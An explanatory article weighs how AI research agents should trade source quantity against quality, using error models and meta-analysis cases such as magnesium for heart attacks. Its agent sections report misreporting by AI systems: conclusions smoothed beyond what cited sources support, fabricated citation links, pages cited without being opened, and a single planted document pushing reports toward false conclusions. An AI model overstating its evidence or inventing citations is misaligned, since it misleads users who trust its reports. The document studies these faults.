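# Should AI research agents weigh many noisy sources or a few curated ones

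## How research agents use sources, and what averaging can fix

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan searches, read sources over many steps and write a conclusion with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer such agents, usually under the name "deep research". Customers use them for market analysis, literature reviews, due diligence and other jobs that would take a person many hours of reading.

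Designers of research agents have to decide how far to trade the number of sources against their quality. An agent can read many sources, whose errors may cancel out, or keep to a few curated ones, which someone has selected because they meet a stated standard of reliability. Doctors who pool clinical trials and economists who combine forecasts face the same decision. The right balance depends largely on what kind of error the sources contain, because averaging removes some kinds but not others.

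### The loop from question to report

Research agents developed from a simpler method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a program runs a search and gives a language model a few passages from the documents it finds, and the model answers from them in a single pass. A research agent can search again as often as it needs to. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), divides the agent's work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer.

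The agent first splits the question into smaller ones, either all at once or one at a time, with earlier answers shaping later queries in the second case. It sends queries to a search engine, which returns titles, URLs and short extracts. It opens some of the pages, takes notes, checks what is still missing, and then searches again or starts to write. The set of tools can be very simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent with three tools, one to search the web, one to fetch a page and one to stop.

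*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the agent's notes as a research state, which holds the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate analysis. Each action updates this state, and the agent writes its final report from it. A page can therefore drop out at several stages before it influences the conclusion, and at each stage the designer can favour breadth or quality.

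### Where breadth competes with quality

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that users can list particular websites and either confine the agent to them (exclusion) or give them more weight while the agent searches the rest of the web (weighting). If the user lists no sites, the search engine's ranking determines much of what the agent reads, and it can favor poor sources. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that early versions of their research agent kept choosing pages written to rank well in search engines over better sources further down, such as academic PDFs. Adding rules about source quality to the agent's instructions helped.

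Research agents differ in whether they open the sources they find. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) recorded 36 runs in which two agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, issuing 450 queries in total. The agent running on an OpenAI model opened official documents and searched inside them. The agent running on an Anthropic model had a tool for opening pages but never used it, and wrote all its reports from search results. Long reference lists can hide such shallow reading. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. By contrast, the agent instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) require opening several pages from different sources to gather diverse evidence.

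What the agent keeps is harder to observe. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. In Anthropic's 2025 system the limit was 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory, and helper agents read in parallel and passed back condensed findings, which loses some information. The number of sources that reach the final report varies widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts 113 links per query for a Gemini research agent and 41 for OpenAI's, against 3 to 24 for ordinary models with a search tool. Of these two agents, the one that gave more links was less reliable, with 13.3% of the Gemini agent's links fabricated, compared with 3.5% of the OpenAI agent's.

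Finally, the agent has to settle conflicts between the sources it has kept. Singha Roy and colleagues studied a failure they call smoothing, in which a report states a conclusion more firmly or more broadly than its cited documents warrant. Their method extracts a report's main conclusions, then has one AI agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for qualifications and contradictions. A model then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. For every system and question set, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or worse, and for Gemini Deep Research the figure was 85 to 93%.

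The role of breadth is unclear. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more (a correlation of 0.37, just short of the usual threshold for significance), but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. Shallow reading doesn't explain the differences between systems either, since Luna, at 19%, was one of the two that smoothed least.

An agent may also settle a conflict by a standard that nobody gave it. Sharma and Suchdev asked for special attention to long-term growth. In the reports where it ranked Microsoft and Alphabet, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk and preferred Microsoft. The Anthropic agent went by the pace of growth and preferred Alphabet.

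### Four faults a source can have

Suppose an agent is searching for the percentage of a country's firms that use a new technology, and it finds several web pages that each give an estimate.

Some of the error in those estimates is noise, meaning random error that differs from page to page. For example, one page reports a survey of two hundred firms that happened to include too many adopters, and another reports a survey that included too few. Averaging reduces noise because errors above and below the true value partly cancel.

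A shared bias is an error in the same direction across sources. If every survey reached firms through the internet, and firms that answer online surveys adopt technology sooner, all the estimates of adoption come out too high. Averaging in a hundred more such surveys would make the result more precise, but it would still be too high.

Dependence means that sources err together because they draw on the same origin. Ten news articles may all report one survey, and if that survey's estimate is too high by chance, all ten repeat the error. On a single question, dependence looks just like a shared bias. Over many questions the two differ, because the common error changes sign from one origin to the next while a bias keeps its direction. An agent can dilute dependence by finding articles that trace back to other surveys, but this won't remove a bias that all the surveys share.

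The remaining fault is a false figure published to mislead. Honest pages dilute it, but whoever planted it can choose how far off it is and how many pages carry it, so no fixed number of honest pages is enough.

### Twenty noisy sources against two good ones

To compare policies one needs a measure of error. The usual one is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between an estimate and the truth. Let each source have random error with standard deviation s, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. If k sources are independent and unbiased, the mean squared error of their average is

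s²/k

Averaging twenty noisy sources, each with s = 10 percentage points, gives a mean squared error of 100/20 = 5. Averaging two curated sources that are twice as accurate, with s = 5, gives 25/2 = 12.5. The noisy sources produce the more accurate average, even though each is less accurate than either curated source. One curated source carries as much information as four noisy ones, so two curated sources are equivalent to only eight of the twenty.

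A shared bias of size b changes the formula to

s²/k + b²

The second term does not contain k. With twenty noisy sources and two unbiased curated ones, the twenty are more accurate on average as long as 5 + b² is below 12.5, or b is below about 2.7 points. A bias of that size is small next to the ten-point errors of the individual sources, and an agent could not detect it from the scatter of its twenty estimates.

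Dependence needs one more quantity, the correlation r between the errors of any two sources. The variance of an average adds up k terms for the sources themselves, each s², and k(k − 1) terms for the pairs, each rs², and divides the total by k². The result is s²/k multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r. In other words, k dependent sources do the work of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of sources. As k grows it approaches 1/r and never passes it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such bounds for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

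In the example, with a correlation of 0.3 and no bias, the twenty sources are worth about three independent ones, and the mean squared error of their average rises from 5 to about 33.5. Bara (2026) derives the same formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* by splitting each report's error into one part from its origin and one part of its own. The correlation r is the origin's share of the variance. Here 30 of the 100 units of variance come from the common origin and 70 from the individual page. Averaging twenty pages reduces the 70 to 3.5 but leaves the 30 unchanged.

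The table gives the mean squared error of a plain average when each source has s = 10.

| Number of sources | Independent, no bias | Independent noise plus a shared bias of 3 | Correlation of 0.3, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 109 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 59 | 65 |
| 5 | 20 | 29 | 44 |
| 20 | 5 | 14 | 33.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 30.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 9 | 30 |

The two curated sources, with an error of 12.5, beat the twenty once the correlation among the twenty exceeds about 0.08, so in this example very little copying among web pages would erase the advantage of numbers. Curated sources can share an origin too, and a correlation of 0.3 between the two would raise their error to 16.25. Breadth helps more when the pages draw on separate origins. If the twenty pages trace back to four separate surveys, five pages to each, with the correlation of 0.3 only among pages that share a survey, the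 error of their average falls from 33.5 to 11. That is lower than the error of the two curated sources, and it requires no more reading than before.

Dependence also damages calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are true. An agent that treated the twenty correlated sources as independent would report its average with a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way. If the errors are normal, the truth would lie inside that margin only about 55% of the time. Bara measured the effect by having a language model estimate revenue from short memos about invented companies, then pooling its estimates with a formula that assumes independence. The nominal 95% interval contained the truth 94% of the time with one estimate per memo, but 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo.

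### Questions with a yes-or-no answer

Many questions that people give to research agents have no number for an answer. Did the company know about the defect? Does the drug work? Here a source's quality is the probability p that it is right. If a source says yes, and is equally reliable in both directions, its statement multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p). Independent sources multiply the odds one after another, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each source then gets a vote of weight

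log(p/(1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 (in natural logarithms), and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one good source counts as much as about 5.4 weak sources that agree. If the good source says yes and five weak ones say no, an agent that began undecided should still lean towards yes, at about 54%, but a sixth weak source saying no should tip it to no.

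That comparison counts agreeing sources, but weak sources do not all agree. Twenty independent ones that are each right 60% of the time split twelve to eight on average. That is a margin of four, short of the 5.4 needed to match the single good source. Their majority is right about 81% of the time, and it takes around forty of them to match the good source.

A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, so ignoring it loses no information. One that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because its yes is evidence for no. An agent that knew a website was reliably wrong could learn more from it than from one that is right slightly more than half the time.

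Dependence is as harmful here as it was with numbers. In the smallest case, which Bara gives, two reports are each right 70% of the time and both give the answer yes. If they are independent, the probability of yes is about 84.5%. If the second is a copy of the first, it is 70%. The reports read the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can give the right probability in both. An agent needs to know the lineage of each report, the chain back to the study, witness or document it came from.

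Several writers often read the same document and each make some mistakes, so their reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, computed exact weights for three agreeing reports that share a source, each right 65% of the time. With no correlation, they count as three independent reports. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as 1.70, at 0.6 as 1.27, and exact copies count as one. The formula for numerical estimates would give 1.88 at 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, so it is a fair guide to yes-or-no questions but slightly overstates the evidence when the reports all agree. Language models vary in whether they discount correlated reports unaided.

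This ceiling also limits panels of AI models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items for which a hundred people had supplied the answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

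A majority vote of the nine models scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best model scored 84.2% and the majority vote 77.7%. Errors on web pages may not correlate at 0.39 as the models' errors did, but this case shows that having different makers is weak evidence that sources err independently.

### When there is a reason to leave a source out

The agent can also combine the twenty noisy sources with the two curated ones. If their numerical estimates are independent and unbiased, the best average weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which is 1/100 for a noisy source and 1/25 for a curated one. These weights add up to 0.28, so the mean squared error of the average is 1/0.28, or about 3.6, compared with 5 for the noisy sources alone and 12.5 for the curated ones alone. Each curated source gets four times the weight of a noisy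 one, but the noisy sources together still account for about 71% of the total weight.

Combining all the sources still works better than using only the curated ones when the noisy sources' errors are correlated. If the twenty noisy sources have a correlation of 0.3 with each other but none with the curated pair, the best combination gives the twenty a total weight of about 27% and has an error of about 9.1, compared with 12.5 for the curated pair alone. The agent also doesn't need to exclude a source with a known bias, since it can subtract the bias. When the agent knows how reliable its sources are, it therefore has reason to discard only exact copies and coin-flips, which add no information.

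It can come from not knowing how reliable the sources are. Suppose the agent gives the two curated sources the weights above, but the curator was wrong about them and their standard deviation is 20 instead of 5. The error of the weighted average rises from 3.6 to about 18.9, while a plain average of all twenty-two would have an error of 5.8. An agent on the open web rarely has a track record for the pages it finds, and it knows even less about how their errors correlate. A rule that admits some sources and rejects the rest gives them weights of one and zero, which is a crude way to use what a curator knows about reliability, and if the curator knows nothing, it only throws away data.

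Reading also costs money. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task uses about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens and costs $1 to $3, while a task for the more thorough version uses up to 160 searches and 900,000 tokens and costs $3 to $7. The extra reading helps less when the sources are correlated. Going from twenty independent noisy sources to forty cuts the error from 5 to 2.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the same doubling cuts it only from 33.5 to 31.75, while opening the two curated pages instead would have cut it to 9.1. An agent with a limited budget should open the most informative pages first and stop when the next one is no longer worth its price. This reason for selecting sources weakens as reading gets cheaper.

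Some people also plant falsehoods. One planted page that is 60 points off moves the plain average of twenty honest pages by almost 3 points, enough to erase its advantage over the curated pair. Weighting does not protect against this if the page imitates the marks of a reliable source. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a single misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. All the formulas above assume that errors are accidental. When someone chooses an error with the agent's weights in mind, a rule that excludes the page can work better than any weight the agent would have given it.

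## Magnesium for heart attacks: many small trials against one large trial

Sources can err in the same direction even when nobody has planted the errors. During the 1980s, several small trials suggested that magnesium, given intravenously soon after a heart attack, roughly halved the risk of death. In 1995, a trial with 58,050 patients found no benefit. The small trials had seemed credible because they assigned patients to magnesium at random, the design doctors trust most for testing a treatment. Yet the largest trials contradict their pooled result, and two standard pooling methods give different answers about how much the 1995 trial should have changed it.

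### From 1,301 patients to 58,050

*Effects of intravenous magnesium in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (Teo, Yusuf and colleagues, 1991) is a meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of several others into one estimate. It covered seven trials with 1,301 patients. Of the 657 patients who received magnesium, 25 (3.8%) died, against 53 (8.2%) of the 644 who did not. Teo and colleagues compared patients only with others in the same trial and found an odds ratio of 0.45. This is the odds of death with magnesium divided by the odds without it, so magnesium was associated with a 55% reduction in the odds of death. They asked for large trials to confirm or refute the finding.

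The next trial, LIMIT-2, enrolled 2,316 patients in Leicester and reported in 1992 that magnesium cut deaths by about a quarter, though the result only just reached statistical significance. A 1993 meta-analysis combined LIMIT-2 with the seven earlier trials. Egger and Davey Smith (1995) recount in *Misleading meta-analysis* that this meta-analysis led to a call for hospitals to adopt magnesium without further delay.

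By then the Fourth International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-4) was already enrolling patients at 1,086 hospitals in 31 countries. *ISIS-4* (ISIS-4 Collaborative Group, 1995) reported slightly more deaths with magnesium than without it. That small excess could be due to chance, but chance was unlikely to have hidden a benefit as large as the one the small trials had found. In 2002, a further trial, MAGIC, reported no difference.

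| Evidence | Patients | Deaths with magnesium | Deaths without | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small trials (1991) | 1,301 | 25 of 657 | 53 of 644 | 0.45 (about 0.33 to 0.67) |
| LIMIT-2 (1992) | 2,316 | 90 of 1,159 | 118 of 1,157 | 0.74 (0.56 to 0.99) |
| ISIS-4 (1995) | 58,050 | 2,216 of 29,011 | 2,103 of 29,039 | 1.06 (1.00 to 1.12) |
| MAGIC (2002) | 6,213 | 475 of 3,113 | 472 of 3,100 | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) |

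### How a meta-analysis weighs its studies

The work begins with a search for every relevant study, including obscure ones. For a later review, *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction*, the reviewers searched three international databases, one of them back to 1966, and a Chinese one back to 1978. They then applied rules about patients, treatment and design, which left 26 randomised trials.

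Next, the analyst calculates an effect and a variance for each trial. With deaths, the effect is usually the logarithm of the odds ratio. Its variance is approximately

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

where a and b are the numbers who died and survived with the treatment, and c and d are the same numbers without it. For LIMIT-2 this gives 1/90 + 1/1,069 + 1/118 + 1/1,039, or about 0.0215. For ISIS-4 it gives 0.0010. The deaths contribute most of the variance because they are the smaller numbers, so a trial's precision depends mainly on how many of its patients die.

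The simplest way to combine the trials is a fixed-effect model. It assumes that all trials estimate one true effect and differ only because of noise, and it weights each trial by the inverse of its variance, like the best average of independent, unbiased sources described earlier. With the nine trials available in 1995 (the seven small ones, LIMIT-2 and ISIS-4), ISIS-4 gets about 94% of the weight, LIMIT-2 4% and the seven small trials together just over 1%. The combined odds ratio is 1.03, with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.10, so magnesium appears to have no effect.

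But the results of the nine trials vary more than one would expect from noise alone. The usual check divides each trial's squared distance from the combined estimate by that trial's variance, then adds up the results. If the trials differed only through noise, the total would be about 8, one less than the number of trials. For the magnesium trials it is about 22. Statisticians call the excess variation heterogeneity, and by the common measure I² it makes up about 64% of the variation between these trials.

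A random-effects model allows for heterogeneity by assuming that the true effect itself varies from trial to trial, perhaps because patients or doses differ. It estimates the variance of those true effects, τ², and adds it to the variance of every trial. The weight of a trial becomes

1/(v + τ²)

where v is the trial's own variance. For the nine trials the standard method puts τ² at about 0.123. One of the small trials had 270 patients and a variance of 0.171. Under the fixed-effect model, ISIS-4 counts 171 times as much as this trial. Under the random-effects model the two variances become 0.124 and 0.295, and ISIS-4 counts only 2.4 times as much.

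The seven small trials, in which 78 patients died, now get 40% of the weight together, LIMIT-2 gets 28%, and ISIS-4, in which 4,319 patients died, gets 32%. The combined odds ratio falls to 0.68, with an interval of 0.46 to 1.01. This is a reduction of nearly a third in the odds of death, just short of statistical significance, although ISIS-4, by far the largest trial, found no reduction.

Adding more small trials to the pool makes the apparent benefit significant. *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* combined the magnesium trials in steps and showed the results to eight reviewers. It reports that, with 20 trials including ISIS-4, the fixed-effect model showed no effect and the random-effects model showed a significant benefit. It explains that the two models will disagree in this way whenever a very large trial finds no effect and smaller trials find one.

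Random-effects weights make sense if magnesium worked in some hospitals and not in others, because ISIS-4 would then give a very precise estimate for its own mixture of hospitals but little information about the rest. But if the small trials differ from the large one because they are biased, the model wrongly counts that bias as real variation between settings, which gives the small trials more weight. Adding MAGIC to the nine trials moves the random-effects estimate to 0.86 (0.70 to 1.06), which still favours magnesium, although neither of the two largest trials found any benefit.

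### What the small trials had in common

One reason small trials err in the same direction is publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more often than others. A small trial has to show a large effect to be statistically significant. The trial with 270 patients needed an odds ratio below about 0.44, while ISIS-4 could have reached significance with 0.94. If journals and researchers favour significant results, published small trials will therefore exaggerate the effect the most.

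Analysts look for this pattern with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its size or precision. Results from small studies scatter widely and those from large studies cluster, so without bias the points should form a symmetrical funnel around the true value. Egger and Davey Smith drew one plot for magnesium and one for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. The streptokinase plot was symmetrical, and the pooled estimate from its trials agreed with the later large trials. The magnesium plot had a gap where small trials with unfavourable results should have been.

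Egger and Davey Smith also tested whether the original search had been too narrow. They searched specialist journals by hand, looked beyond English-language publications, and found five more small trials. All five favoured magnesium, two of them significantly. Reading more of the published trials would only have strengthened the false conclusion, because the missing evidence was probably unpublished.

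Unpublished trials may not be the whole explanation. An early report of one magnesium trial showed a significant reduction in cardiac deaths, but the reduction was no longer significant when the researchers analysed all patients in the groups they had been randomly assigned to. The same trial reported 16 deaths from other causes over nine months, but a later paper mentioned only eight over 22 months. Statisticians use the term "small-study effects" for the tendency of small studies to show larger effects, whatever the cause. Besides unpublished results, the causes include fabrication and poor methods, which quality scales and the GRADE system for rating evidence are meant to capture. Small trials may also treat different patients, in which case their larger effects could be real.

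Where small-study effects come from bias, the small trials share that bias, so adding more of them does not remove it. The seven original trials were already significant at the 0.001 level, so chance was an unlikely explanation, but the significance test could not detect an error that the trials had in common.

Some pools of small trials deserve trust. By 1977 the streptokinase trials, taken together, showed a highly significant fall in deaths, but doctors did not widely recommend such drugs until about ten years later, after two very large trials. Egger and Davey Smith advised against trusting meta-analyses made up only of small trials, and wanted several high-quality, medium-sized trials as well. They also called for registers that list trials when they begin, so that unfavourable ones could not go unnoticed.

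### The argument about timing

Another explanation, from defenders of magnesium, was that ISIS-4 gave it too late. In animals, magnesium can limit damage to the heart muscle. If it works by protecting the muscle when blood flow returns, it has to be in the blood by then. Doctors in LIMIT-2 gave the first dose before any clot-dissolving drug, according to *Long-term outcome after intravenous magnesium sulphate in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (1994). Doctors in ISIS-4 generally waited until about an hour after clot-dissolving treatment began, and half of the patients entered the trial more than eight hours after their symptoms started.

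The ISIS-4 group responded to this objection with results for the patients it applied to least. Among more than 23,000 patients who entered the trial within six hours, 7.9% died with magnesium and 7.6% without it. About three quarters of the early patients who received both treatments started magnesium within two hours of the clot-dissolving drug, when many of their arteries would still have been blocked. Another 17,000 patients, like most patients in the earlier trials, received no clot-dissolving drug, and 9.3% died both with magnesium and without it.

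These figures weaken the timing argument considerably, but they come from subgroups. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored MAGIC to test early treatment directly. According to NHLBI's *Magnesium in Coronaries (MAGIC)*, the researchers chose high-risk patients and treated them early to maximise any effect of magnesium. The trial compared magnesium with a placebo, which ISIS-4 had not used. Its main report, *Early administration of intravenous magnesium to high-risk patients with acute myocardial infarction* (2002), gives a death rate of about 15% in each group. This was twice the rate in ISIS-4, so low risk cannot explain the lack of benefit.

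The lower end of MAGIC's interval is an odds ratio of about 0.87, which rules out the one-quarter reduction reported in LIMIT-2 and the halving in the small trials, but not a small benefit. Together with ISIS-4, this result makes bias or luck in the early trials a much better explanation for the conflict than late treatment. The review of 26 trials concluded that the evidence did not support using magnesium. But *The role of magnesium in cardiac arrest*, published in 2024, describes magnesium's effect on heart attack prognosis as still under debate, citing both LIMIT-2 and ISIS-4. The 2024 review's passage on the conflict does not discuss MAGIC, so an agent that relied on it would miss that trial.

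### Doubt as an extra trial

In *Being sceptical about meta-analyses*, Higgins and Spiegelhalter (2002) reanalysed the magnesium case with Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior, a statement of what one believed before seeing them. Their sceptical prior was that large benefits from a simple treatment are unlikely. They found that in 1993, before ISIS-4, this prior would have suitably tempered a reader's enthusiasm for magnesium after the small trials, but only in combination with a random-effects model.

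A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the sceptic's prior centres on no effect and puts a 95% probability on an odds ratio between 0.75 and 1.33. This prior acts like an extra trial that found no effect and was about as precise as LIMIT-2. Combining it with a fixed-effect analysis of the eight trials from before ISIS-4 gives an odds ratio of 0.79 (0.66 to 0.96), which still looks like a real benefit. Combining it with a random-effects analysis gives 0.86 (0.67 to 1.09), and a doctor would have reason to wait.

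The random-effects model treats the disagreement among the eight trials as a sign that they provide less information about the average effect, so the prior counts for more. That helps here, but once ISIS-4 is in the pool, the same allowance for disagreement misleads by taking weight away from the most informative trial. Higgins and Spiegelhalter concluded that neither model is appropriate with the large trial included. They also tried models in which the effect depends on a trial's size or its patients' risk, and warned that the results can be sensitive to assumptions that look harmless.

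### Is magnesium typical?

*Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier et al., 1997) measured how well meta-analyses predict the results of large trials. It compared 19 meta-analyses with 12 later trials of the same treatments, across 40 outcomes. Each trial had at least 1,000 patients and was published in one of four leading medical journals from 1991 to 1994. When a meta-analysis had found a significant benefit, the large trial failed to confirm it 32% of the time. When a meta-analysis had found no significant benefit, the large trial found one 33% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.35 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

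These figures overstate the conflict, because a benefit that is just significant in one analysis and just short of it in the other counts as a disagreement even if the two estimates are close. Both estimates pointed in the same direction in 80% of the comparisons, and they were never significant in opposite directions. They differed significantly from each other in only 5 of the 40 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about two. The meta-analysis had missed a benefit in slightly more than half of the disagreements, so exaggeration was not the only problem.

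Large trials also disagree with one another. Among 289 pairs of large trials that studied the same treatment, patients and outcome, 73% had statistically compatible results, and kappa was 0.40. That is about as much agreement as meta-analyses reach with large trials. An earlier comparison, *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* (Cappelleri et al., 1996), found that small and large studies were usually compatible and that 10 of the 15 disagreements had plausible explanations. Magnesium counts as a success for meta-analysis in the LeLorier study, because the period that study covered ended before ISIS-4 came out.

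Asymmetrical funnel plots may help to identify meta-analyses that a large trial would contradict. *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues, 1997) compared eight meta-analyses with later large trials. Four disagreed with the large trial, all by showing a larger effect, and three of those four had asymmetrical funnel plots. None of the four that agreed had one. Eight is a very small sample, but the paper also found asymmetry in 38% of a sample of meta-analyses from journals and 13% of a sample from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in systematic reviews.

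Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, matched 15 psychology meta-analyses with replication projects on the same topics. In these projects, every laboratory follows one protocol, and the researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so they cannot choose the analysis that looks best or leave the result unpublished. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 pairs. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications did, and three statistical corrections for bias did little to reduce the difference.

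In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) replied that the meta-analyses were still informative. Topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses also tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. The line they fitted through the 15 pairs predicts a replication effect of 0.8 times the meta-analytic one, minus 0.18, in units of standard deviations. A published average of 0.40 would suggest a replication effect of about 0.14. Fifteen topics are too few to estimate this correction precisely, but applying it to a biased literature is better than taking the published averages at face value or ignoring them.

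They also doubted that publication bias explained the whole gap. For 13 of the meta-analyses, they discarded every significant result in the expected direction, as if each had been published only because it was significant. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of these meta-analyses the effect was still larger than the replication estimate. This test assumes that publication depends only on whether a result is significant and favourable, so it could miss other kinds of selection. Part of the gap may also reflect real differences between the original studies and the replications. In one experiment, imagining contact with a member of another group makes people more willing to meet such a person. The original studies chose groups to suit local conditions, while 34 of the 35 replication sites used Muslims as the other group, even though attitudes to Muslims probably differ across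 the nine countries involved.

### When averaging a tenth of the studies beats averaging all of them

If small studies carry most of the bias, an analyst could leave them out. In *Could It Be Better to Discard 90% of the Data?*, Stanley, Jarrell and Doucouliagos (2010) tested an extreme version of this idea by averaging only the most precise 10% of estimates, those with the smallest standard errors. An estimate's standard error is the typical size of its random error.

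The method works because selection for significance biases precise studies less. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers report only significant benefits, meaning estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the average reported benefit is about 2.34 standard errors, all of it bias. That is 1.17 for studies with a standard error of 0.5, but only 0.23 for studies with a standard error of 0.1.

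Stanley and colleagues simulated literatures of 40 or 80 studies with a true effect of either 0 or 1. In a set share of the studies, the simulated researchers kept drawing new data until they had a significant positive result. The table gives the mean squared error of each method, multiplied by 1,000, for literatures of 80 studies with little heterogeneity.

| True effect | Share of studies selected for significance | Plain average | Fixed effect | Random effects | Most precise tenth |
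|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 0 | 50% | 221 | 155 | 186 | 88 |
| 0 | 100% | 875 | 603 | 603 | 310 |
| 1 | 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 | 100% | 71 | 25 | 28 | 13 |

Without selection, discarding 90% of the studies more than quadruples the error. When half the studies are selected and there is no true effect, keeping only the top tenth gives an error 60% lower than that of the plain average. The plain average is then too high by 0.47, and the square of this shared bias, 0.221, accounts for nearly all of its error. The top tenth has more noise, but its bias is only 0.28.

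The advantage generally appears when at least half of the studies have been subject to selection, although at exactly half, with a real effect, the fixed-effect average can still do slightly better. The method also needs enough studies. With 40, the top tenth contains only four, and at a true effect of 1 and 50% selection its error is 26, against 10 for the fixed-effect average. The method also doesn't remove all bias. When the true effect was zero and three quarters of the 80 studies were subject to selection, its 95% interval contained the true value only 18% of the time.

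In real research, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Across 1,474 estimates of how minimum wages affect employment, the average implies that a 10% rise in the minimum wage cuts employment by about 1.9%, while the most precise tenth implies a cut of about 0.2%. For countries that join a common currency, the estimated increase in trade falls from 136% to 10%. These examples show how much the estimates depend on the method, but because nobody knows the true values, the evidence that the smaller figures are closer to the truth comes from the simulations.

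Of the nine magnesium trials of 1995, the most precise tenth is ISIS-4 alone, so the rule would have given the answer that MAGIC later supported. But precision can mislead when the large studies share a fault. A survey of a million people who chose to take part has a tiny standard error and may still be badly biased. The rule also requires a standard error for every estimate. A research agent can usually find or calculate one for a clinical trial, but seldom for a claim on an ordinary web page.

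## Heparin and homoeopathy trials: how the choice of good studies changes the answer

Studies can be selected for their precision, but doctors more often select them by design, meaning how researchers chose the patients, assigned the treatments and measured the results. Selecting by design should remove biases that averaging leaves in. But someone has to decide which studies count as good, and in two well-known sets of trials, on heparin and homoeopathy, that decision changed the conclusion.

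### Ranking designs, then grading the evidence

An evidence hierarchy ranks study types by how far their results should be trusted. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published an influential one in 1979, while deciding which routine check-ups doctors should offer. It ranked properly randomised trials highest, followed by well-designed studies that compare groups of patients without assigning their treatment, then comparisons between times or places with and without the treatment, and finally the opinions of respected authorities. The evidence-based medicine movement, which got its name in the early 1990s, taught doctors to use such rankings.

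Randomised trials rank highest because they guard against confounding. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people who receive a treatment in ordinary care. If doctors give a drug mainly to their healthier patients, those patients may live longer even if the drug does nothing. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and these differences shrink as a trial grows. The hierarchy therefore ranks study designs by their likely bias, not by their noise.

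A badly run randomised trial can be more biased than a careful observational study. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group began to develop in 2000, therefore treats study design only as a starting point. Reviewers apply it to all the evidence on one outcome, such as deaths within a month. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty and evidence from observational studies at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem.

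| Reason to lower certainty | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Faults in how researchers ran the studies |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ more than chance would explain |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes other than those in question |
| Imprecision | An interval too wide to settle the question |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies are missing |

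They can also raise the rating, usually for observational studies, if the effect is very large, bigger doses have bigger effects, or confounding probably worked against the finding. *Interventions for treating patients with chikungunya virus infection-related rheumatic and musculoskeletal disorders* gives an example of such confounding, in which the treated patients were sicker to begin with and still did better.

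The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "low" means that it may be substantially different. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) rated their own evidence as low in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs compared with those assessed in randomized trials*. They started at high and took off one level for risk of bias and one for unexplained inconsistency.

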